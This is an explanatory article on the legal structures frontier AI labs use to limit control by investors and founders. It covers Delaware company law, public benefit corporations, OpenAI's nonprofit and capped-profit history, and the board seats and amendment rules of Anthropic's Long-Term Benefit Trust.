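# Governance safeguards and exit plans at frontier AI labs

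## Who controls a company, and why AI labs add safeguards

Governance safeguards at frontier AI labs are legal arrangements meant to stop investors, a parent company or a lab's own leaders from misusing control of powerful AI. A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the history of these safeguards comes from three labs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a charity and later placed the charity's board over a business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave a trust the right to choose most of its directors. The leaders of DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years looking for a way to reduce Google's control. An exit plan sets out how a lab, or its leaders and staff, would separate from an owner or investor if such safeguards failed.

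### How shareholders control an ordinary company

Delaware company law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, as it does the many other large US companies incorporated in that state. Shareholders own a company there but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. The board normally hires the chief executive and can dismiss them.

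Shareholders have the most influence over a company when they elect its directors, usually at an annual meeting, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*, part of an online law textbook. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually also remove a director before the term ends, without giving a reason. A shareholder who wants a new chief executive must therefore act indirectly, by winning enough votes to replace directors and then relying on the new directors to make the change.

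In board elections, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, unless the company has chosen other rules, as the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* allows. Somebody with 50.1% of the votes can therefore fill every seat open to that vote, leaving none for the other shareholders.

The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is a company's founding legal document and sets its purpose, share classes and voting rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board must normally propose an amendment, and then the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. The board can therefore block an amendment by not proposing it. Founders can also make a rule harder to change by requiring a supermajority, a threshold above one half such as 75%, which later shareholders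 can repeal only by meeting that same threshold.

### Votes without profits, and profits without votes

Control rights are powers to elect or remove directors and to vote on or block major decisions. Economic rights are claims on a company's profits and sale value. In the simplest company, a person with a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes and a tenth of the claim on profits and sale value. But a company may issue several classes of shares with different voting rights and claims on profit, and the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* permits a class with limited votes or none.

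Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold 10 of them, with ten votes each, and the public holds 90, with one vote each. If the company pays out $100 in profit, the founders get $10 and the public gets $90. But in an election the founders cast 100 votes against the public's 90, so they can choose the whole board with a tenth of the economic stake. The founders of Facebook and Google received ten-vote shares like these, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*. Founders can lose this control by selling shares, because charters commonly cut such a share to one vote when a founder sells it. In the example, selling one share would leave the founders with 90 votes against 91.

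Anthropic removed that limit when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its seven co-founders own a company that holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep a say over that vote. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have a full claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, before a small dilution from extra shares sold in the offering.

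### Duties and legal forms

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which bars them from putting their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Judges rarely second-guess directors' decisions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that a decision stands even if it turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of an ordinary company may weigh the interests of employees or the public only so far as doing so also benefits shareholders financially.

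A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. In July 2026 a Delaware court applied this duty to a change of control for the first time. It held that PBC directors, unlike ordinary ones, have no overriding duty to get shareholders the best price, as Cooley reported. This gives a safety-minded board more discretion but doesn't require it to rank safety above profit. It also doesn't change how directors are elected, so shareholders who care mainly about returns can still vote for directors who share their priorities. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

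A charity has a public purpose and no owners. It may earn money, but it must spend any surplus on its purpose, and in return it pays no tax on most of its income. OpenAI's founders chose this form in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for frontier models (Frazier 2025, *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). They kept the charity and set up a for-profit company beneath it. Under this arrangement, called nonprofit control, a charity's board governs a company, usually by choosing the company's directors.

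A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its board strays from its purpose. In the United States, the job of holding the board to that purpose falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over OpenAI, and in May 2025 the company dropped a plan to end nonprofit control after talks with both offices. Frazier, a law scholar, doubts that this is a sound way to supervise such companies, arguing that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will. He proposes that Congress create a federal charter for frontier labs.

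In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people. A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no individual beneficiaries, so nobody has an obvious right to complain if the trustees neglect the aim. Delaware law therefore lets the terms appoint someone to enforce the trust (*§ 3556 Trust for other noncharitable purposes*, Justia, 2020). The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, is a purpose trust whose key property is a special share in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the Trust, its terms let Anthropic itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders enforce it. The trustees were meant to check the power of these same parties.

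### Two dangers that pull against each other

Investors may push a lab to put profit ahead of safety. If tests show that a new model behaves dangerously, for example, the chief executive might want to delay its release for six months. The delay would cost shareholders money, and in an ordinary company they can elect directors who will appoint someone less cautious. They may never need to do so, because a chief executive who expects to be replaced has a reason to release the model anyway.

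Frontier AI costs too much for a lab to avoid this by refusing investors' money. Zinner reports that Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's founders also believed that a lab can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales, and that outside laws and norms did not yet restrain AI developers as they restrain the makers of other powerful technologies. Morley and colleagues give these beliefs as the reason for building a restraint into the company itself, which was meant to let it take investors' money without giving investors the final say.

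The other danger is a leader whom nobody can remove. A chief executive may be reckless, may be wrong about how safe a system is, or may want to use powerful AI for personal ends. Ordinarily the board would fire such a person, but that remedy fails if the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board.

A remedy for one of these dangers can make the other worse. Extra votes for founders keep investors from forcing a dangerous release, but also from dismissing a dangerous founder. Anthropic warned buyers in its share filing that holders of its public Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, wrote that the arrangements in the filing protect long-term research from demands for quick returns but also concentrate authority in a small group.

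The Trust keeps Anthropic's founders from having full control because it fills four of the seven board seats. The general shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, fills the other three. The founders' special share is therefore safe only to the extent that the Trust is independent of them. If the trustees deferred to the founders, the share would have removed the investors' check on the founders without replacing it.

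The Trust's original design allowed a supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a kind of failsafe. It protects shareholders if the trustees misuse their position, but it also lets investors dismantle the body that was supposed to restrain them if enough of them agree.

Founders also control companies outside AI. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Ritter also found that technology companies with two or more classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This is some evidence that founder control need not cost investors money. It provides little evidence about safety, because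 the harm from unsafe AI would fall largely on people who own no shares, and share prices may not reflect it.

### Five questions to ask of any structure

1. Who appoints and removes the directors? Whoever fills most of the seats can, through the board, replace the chief executive. Removal needs a separate check. In Delaware, when one share class elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, so Anthropic's founders cannot use their majority of the general vote to unseat the Trust's choices. Vacancies matter too. In early October 2026 the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, so its directors were half of the six then serving, and the chief executive could normally break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

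2. Who can change the rules? A safeguard is weak if the people it restrains can repeal it. The charter may not settle the matter, because trust agreements and contracts among shareholders have amendment rules of their own, and outsiders cannot always read them. When loops wrote, Anthropic had published neither the Trust's governing agreement nor a voting agreement to which the Trust appeared to be a party.

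3. Who can enforce them? Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Depending on the legal form, it may belong to shareholders, an attorney general, a person named in a trust or a party to a contract. The general public, for whose sake the labs say they adopted these safeguards, usually lacks it.

4. Who holds the money, computing power and staff? A board may have every legal power it needs and still lose, if the people who supply these things side with somebody else. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and used it, yet Altman was back within days. Suppliers can matter without having votes. Seven companies bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's public offering, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Contracts with its suppliers govern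 when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company.

5. What happens if the lab must separate? A parent company may agree to a spin-out, in which the unit becomes a separate company. Without that agreement, leaders and staff need a walk-away plan, a prepared way to leave on their own. The parent will probably keep the models and the computers, so the plan depends on how many people would go and on who would pay for them to start again.

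### Main events, 2014 to 2026

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- December 2015: Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple and the excess goes to the nonprofit.
- 2021: DeepMind's long negotiations with Google for more independence end without a deal.
- September 2023: Anthropic announces the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
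- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and reinstates him within days.
- February 2024: Musk sues OpenAI, alleging that it abandoned its founding purpose.
- May 2025: OpenAI says that its nonprofit will keep control.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalisation, the change from a capped-profit company to a PBC with ordinary shares.
- October 2026: Anthropic files publicly to sell shares. Trading began on 19 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced.

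## Choosing a legal form and writing the purpose into it

A purpose clause is the part of a charter that states what an organisation is for. A lab can write much the same promise to benefit humanity into the charter of an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a charity that controls a business. The legal form determines what the promise obliges directors to do and how easily a later board can drop it. It also affects how much money the lab can raise.

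### The ordinary corporation

An ordinary Delaware corporation may announce a public purpose, but its directors must still justify their decisions by the benefit to shareholders. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the motto had no legal force, and critics accuse Google of abandoning it.

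The limit is loose in daily business. A board can defend a cautious release as good for the company's reputation, and a court will seldom question that decision. An offer to buy the company is harder to refuse. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. The directors of an AI lab might face the same problem if a buyer who seemed careless about safety made a similarly high offer.

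A purpose clause in this form is also easy to abandon, because the board and a majority of the voting stock can delete it unless the founders have set a higher threshold. In return, the form doesn't make it harder for the lab to raise money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", as Fortune (2025) reported.

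### The public benefit corporation

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders, which covers almost any respectable aim. According to filings that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to responsible AI development for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions replaced that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Neither wording ranks safety above revenue or describes a test that a model must pass before release.

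The board must balance this purpose against other interests, but the duty does not set how much weight each one gets. Two boards could consider the same evidence and both satisfy the duty, even if one held back a risky model for six months and the other released it at once. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. She told Ortutay that "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

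The law treats directors as having met their duties when they strike the balance if they were informed, had no conflicting interest, and did not make a decision so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director who would lose money from a delayed release can usually vote on the delay and keep this strong protection.

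Directors also owe no duty to the public merely because the charter commits the company to a public benefit. If a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance the interests properly, that is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter makes it so. This affects damages because Delaware allows a charter to excuse directors from paying them for many breaches that involve neither disloyalty nor bad faith.

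Founders who want a stricter clause can use that exception to make a failure to balance interests a breach of the duty of loyalty. They can also tighten the reporting rules. By default, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years that covers its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment. The board chooses the standards and doesn't have to show the statement to anyone but shareholders. The charter or bylaws can require more frequent statements, publication, or certification by an outside body. For an AI lab, publication would at least let outsiders compare what the board promised with what it measured.

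Dropping PBC status takes only an ordinary charter amendment. Delaware used to have special rules for this. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers and on appraisal rights, which let objecting shareholders demand the fair value of their shares in cash. The current statute contains neither the special voting requirements nor the appraisal rights, so founders who want a higher threshold must write it into the charter. Otherwise the main obstacle is the board, which can decline to propose the change.

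Ortutay reports that investors generally dislike the PBC form because it gives the board more power at their expense. Few PBCs trade on stock exchanges, and before Anthropic the listed ones were far smaller companies, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Yet Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and $26 billion more in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). No company had ever raised as much by going public. The form did not keep investors away, though an ordinary corporation with the same products might have raised more.

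### Who can sue over the balance

To sue PBC directors over how they balance competing interests, shareholders must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, the minimum is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. According to Open Casebook, an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf.

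The two thresholds are very far apart for a large lab. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a lower figure for nearly the same share price, so the two must have counted the shares differently. If Anthropic had still been private at that price, a group of shareholders would have needed stock worth $35 billion on the higher valuation, or $26 billion on the lower one, to sue. Listing cut the requirement to $2 million, or 20,583 shares at the closing price, which two thousand people with $1,000 of stock each could reach together.

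While Anthropic was private, Amazon and Google could each have met the 2% test alone. Both profited from the company's growth as investors and suppliers, so they had little reason to complain that it was releasing products too quickly. A listed company's shareholders are more varied, and some may have bought stock because they care about safety. Those who do must still meet the usual conditions for shareholder suits and then overcome the statute's protection for directors. The same rules apply to a shareholder who sues because the board seems too cautious.

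### How xAI dropped the form

Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, shows how easily a company can give up benefit corporation status. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, its stated purpose was to do real good for society and the environment overall. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

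xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to Nevada records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own public purpose. xAI made so little of the change that a year later Fortune still listed it among the labs that had chosen the form, and Musk's own lawyer still called it a PBC in court filings. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, eventually found the records. xAI had never published the expected impact reports, according to a summary of CNBC's findings on Dailymotion.

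The case involves a private Nevada company controlled by its founder. Critics say Nevada law shields companies from their shareholders, but the same thing could happen in Delaware. A founder who controls both the board and a majority of the votes can pass the necessary amendment there too, and a private company has no public investors to tell. Anyone assessing a lab should therefore check the latest charter on file with the state, since the lab's website or its lawyers may be out of date.

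Companies also convert to PBCs, sometimes after going public. Veeva Systems, a software company, went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a PBC eight years later.

### OpenAI's charity and its capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, a form that is much harder to leave. The 2015 charter of OpenAI, Inc. gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It said this technology "will benefit the public" and that OpenAI would seek to release it openly "when applicable". The nonprofit's directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to that purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly to avoid any duty to maximise profit.

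When donations proved too small, OpenAI's leaders kept the charity at the top and built a business underneath it in 2019. The arrangement worked like this:

1. The nonprofit set up several for-profit companies, including OpenAI LP, and its board went on overseeing the whole organisation.
2. Staff moved from the nonprofit to one of the new companies and received equity, a stake in its future profits. Investors could buy equity too.
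3. Every investor and employee saw an operating agreement under which the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", in the words that Frazier quotes.
4. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". They might never get it back, and the board was free to put the mission ahead of their returns.
5. Each investor's profit had a ceiling, at most 100 times the investment. Anything above it would go to the nonprofit.
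6. Investors would get no benefit from licences to AGI, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Those rights stayed with the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity.

Under the 100-times cap, a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion to its investor. The table shows how the money from such a stake would be split.

| Return without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
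|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

A cap on returns does not weaken an investor's interest in profit until returns reach the cap. For a large investor, that point was far off. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, would have reached a 100-times cap only after receiving $1.3 trillion.

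The cap did more to weaken the appeal of extreme gambles. Suppose a plan had a one in 100 chance of returning $10 billion on the $10 million stake, and otherwise returned nothing. Without a cap, the average return would be $100 million, ten times the stake. With the cap, the investor could receive at most $1 billion, so the average return would fall to $10 million and the investor could expect only to break even. This effect is useful if a lab's riskiest projects are also its most profitable ones. But the cap governed only how OpenAI would share its gains, and did not require anybody to test or delay a model.

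OpenAI's nonprofit had to put its mission first, which was a stronger commitment than the duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance its mission with other interests. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier in 2025 that OpenAI had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profits, which a standard PBC would not have. The commitment was also harder to abandon, because the attorneys general could object if the charity gave up its assets or control. The charity could not avoid their oversight by merging into a PBC, because the Delaware Code bars nonprofits of OpenAI's type from such mergers.

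OpenAI raised billions under this structure, but its leaders came to see it as a handicap and removed the profit caps in the 2025 recapitalisation. Research on other companies suggests that a business can succeed under charitable control. Foundations own many firms in some European countries, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews studies that found these firms relatively successful at making profits. The firms tended to do well where the foundation's directors thought of themselves as owners, and to keep their purpose where those directors stayed separate from the managers. Presumably, few of these firms have needed as much capital as a frontier lab.

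Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the drawbacks are larger. They argue that "mission guardians", directors or trustees who can override investors for the sake of a purpose, may harm both investors and the purpose. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven US states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over several months. Unilever then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel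 and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Other things affect a share price over several months, so the dispute may explain only part of that fall. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to study, and the other two are OpenAI and Anthropic. Their point about fundraising is easier to accept. An investor who cannot remove a guardian will want a lower price or a way to exit the investment, and Fried expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure makes it harder to sell shares. He also notes that guardians can slow a business down, because managers must get one more group to agree.

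### Why scholars expect stated purposes to erode

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave the process its usual name, amoral drift, in a 2017 paper on public companies. For example, a bidder might offer $120 a share for a lab trading at $100, planning to raise profits by cutting the safety budget. A shareholder with a few hundred shares might give up the extra $20 on each to keep the lab careful if the choice were hers. But her shares will not decide the outcome, so she feels no responsibility for it and sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. The lab's directors expect this, so they cut the safety budget first to keep control. Hart and Zingales add that many boards would do so even without a bidder, because they believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

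Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, applied the idea to AI labs after OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in 2023. He argues that nobody can hold a conventional company's directors to a social purpose, while investors can press them hard for profit. The PBC statute changes little here because the people whom unsafe AI might harm cannot sue.

His next premise is that a lab cannot shut investors out, because it needs enormous sums and investors will want control rights in exchange. That looks less certain now than when he wrote. Amazon and Google have put billions into Anthropic and hold shares with almost no votes, though investors may have other means of pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold equity and whom the lab cannot replace. They want profit as much as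 any shareholder does, and they can cripple the company, employees by leaving and suppliers by cutting off its computing power. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so its staff had a great deal to lose from a board that put the mission first. The chapter acknowledges that its account of their motives in 2023 is speculative.

Tallarita then considers whether a detailed contract could protect a lab's purpose. It might forbid the lab to sell certain assets to for-profit firms or to pay executives in stock options, but it could not specify whom to hire as chief executive, when to dismiss that person, or how to weigh safety against sales in unforeseen situations. A lab bound by too many fixed rules would also fall behind its competitors. The board must therefore keep wide discretion. This means the purpose will last only as long as the directors care about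 it, and outsiders cannot easily judge the directors' character.

From this he concludes that a lab should give outsiders both the legal power and a financial reason to enforce its purpose. He also wants labs to disclose their ownership, executive pay and major contracts, as public companies do. Anthropic's listing provides some of this disclosure, but no frontier lab pays outsiders to enforce its mission. Tallarita is not sure that anyone can design such a scheme. He wrote in 2023 that a watertight structure may be possible, but "no corporate planner has come up with one" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). He thought the best remaining hope might be to make safety profitable.

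Defenders of the PBC can reply that its purpose clause removes one cause of drift, which is directors' belief that the law forces them to take the highest bid or release the most profitable model. That belief is mistaken in a PBC, and directors can cite the charter when investors complain. In Gadinis's example, had Twitter been a PBC, its board could have weighed Musk's fitness to run the forum against his price. The Delaware ruling of July 2026, that PBC directors have no overriding duty to get shareholders the best price, supports this reading. The clause can help a board that already wants to be careful, even if nobody can force a careless board to obey it.

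Some scholars consider the benefit small, because judges already defer to the directors of ordinary corporations on most decisions. That objection is weaker when a company is for sale, because ordinary directors then have the least freedom and a lab's purpose may be most at risk. A more serious problem is that the same deference protects PBC directors who favour profit, and the clause does nothing to keep a cautious director in office.

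## Deciding who elects the directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Public benefit status allows directors to put safety before profit, but shareholders can still elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic's founders thought this gave directors too little reason to protect people outside the company. In September 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder". The Trust has no stake in Anthropic's profits and uses its votes to choose directors.

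### How the Trust works

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law and shares Anthropic's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. It has seats for five trustees, who hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a majority can drop a colleague within a year. Shareholders and managers have no vote on who stays.

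The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created for it after a funding round in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, Class T has no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters, but its holder can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees therefore influence model releases indirectly, by choosing directors who oversee the chief executive. If the trustees think their directors are neglecting safety, they can replace them, but the filing gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI.

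The trustees must also use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance that public benefit law requires, so they can't pursue safety regardless of other interests. Anthropic expected them to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on rare, extreme risks. It gave the example of ensuring that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers, or to secure them against theft by governments, even if a competitor reached the market first.

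Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect directors, partly so that it could correct mistakes in an untried design. The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The last stage was due on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader quoted this rule in a comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about the company's charter. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

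Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, describes a rule that required Anthropic to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. The LessWrong writer loops found that the September 2026 charter also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model. Notice doesn't give the trustees a veto, but it gives them time to speak to their directors or replace them.

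### The seven board seats in autumn 2026

On 7 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed to go public, loops listed the seats as follows.

| Seats | Who elects them | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president and board chair |
| 1 | Holders of voting preferred stock, a class sold to investors | Yasmin Razavi, who joined after leading an investment round |
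| 4 | The Trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one vacancy |

The vacancy dated from May, when Jay Kreps, the first director the Trust elected, resigned. A conflict of interest was the presumed reason.

The public offering closed on 20 November, as Anthropic announced. The Trust kept its right to four seats, but the founders now control the election of the other three directors through their Class F share.

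Four of the seven votes can pass any proposal that needs a simple majority. With one seat empty, the board could split 3–3. The September charter let the chief executive break such a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The table shows the outcome if the Trust's directors all voted one way and the other three all voted the other.

| Proposal | Six directors serving | Seven directors serving |
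|---|---|---|
| The Trust's directors propose to delay a model | 3–3; the chief executive can defeat it | Passes 4–3 |
| The other directors propose to release a model | 3–3; the chief executive can carry it | Fails 3–4 |
| The Trust's directors propose to dismiss the chief executive | 3–3; he has a conflict, so nobody breaks the tie and it fails | Passes 4–3 |

The empty seat therefore deprived the Trust of its majority and also let the chief executive and two allies release a model over the united opposition of the Trust's directors. A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei might still have passed 3–2 if he had stayed out of it because of his conflict of interest. His sister Daniela might have had a conflict as well.

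The trustees could solve the problem by electing a fourth director, as loops urged. Even then, all four would have to vote together to outvote the rest of the board. If one sided with the founders, the trustees could replace that director, but perhaps only after the model had been released.

### Who the trustees are

Only one of the first five trustees still serves. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, has chaired the Trust from the start. The others were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024.

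In late October 2026 the Trust had four members and an empty seat, according to Lichtenberg. Beside Shah sat:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic announced his appointment on 9 July.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. He joined in October.

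Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom the Trust appointed in January 2026, is missing from this list. *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) describes him as a former California Supreme Court justice and president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In a statement Anthropic published, Shah had welcomed him as someone who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. Trustees must be independent of management, so he could not have kept both positions, which is almost certainly why he left the Trust.

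His move exposes a gap in the rules on independence. Trustees may not own shares while in office, yet Cuéllar went from overseeing the company to working for it in about seven months. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid conflict with the people who could offer it, though there is no sign that Cuéllar favoured management as a trustee. A waiting period, like those some governments impose on former officials, would weaken that incentive.

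Stubbs had a more distant connection to Anthropic. Until a few weeks before his appointment, he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he helped obtain access to Claude and other models in that role. He had dealt with Anthropic on behalf of a customer, which is not the kind of financial interest the Trust's rules exclude.

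### Who can override the Trust

Sources disagree about whether shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Much of the confusion arises because at least two documents govern the Trust. Anthropic's charter creates Class T stock and sets out what its holder may do, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees.

In 2024, AI Lab Watch obtained the charter then in force from the State of Delaware. Any amendment to the Class T provisions had to meet the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold" in one of two ways. Either the founders and two groups of investors each had to approve it separately, or it had to pass a single vote of all the voting stock except Class T. The Trust therefore had no say in the second kind of vote, even over its own survival. The thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the phase-in ended.

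| Stock voting | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | a majority | at least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| Single vote: all voting stock except Class T | at least 75% | at least 85% |

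The last threshold was "at least eighty-five [percent] (85%) of the voting power"; AI Lab Watch supplied the missing word "percent". Non-voting preferred stock did not count under either method.

At least 75% of the board also had to agree to an amendment, which meant four directors on a full board of five. While the Trust could elect only one director, the other four could have approved an amendment without that director's support. Once the Trust could elect three, an amendment needed votes from at least two of them. This protection depended on the trustees filling those seats.

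AI Lab Watch found a further obstacle in the charter, which it read to mean that Class T stock would last until the Trust itself chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away its powers in the meantime. The post's author found this so odd, given the amendment thresholds, that he suspected a misunderstanding. But loops reached a similar conclusion about the September 2026 charter. Converting Class T to ordinary common stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other share classes, and no provision let shareholders override the Trust.

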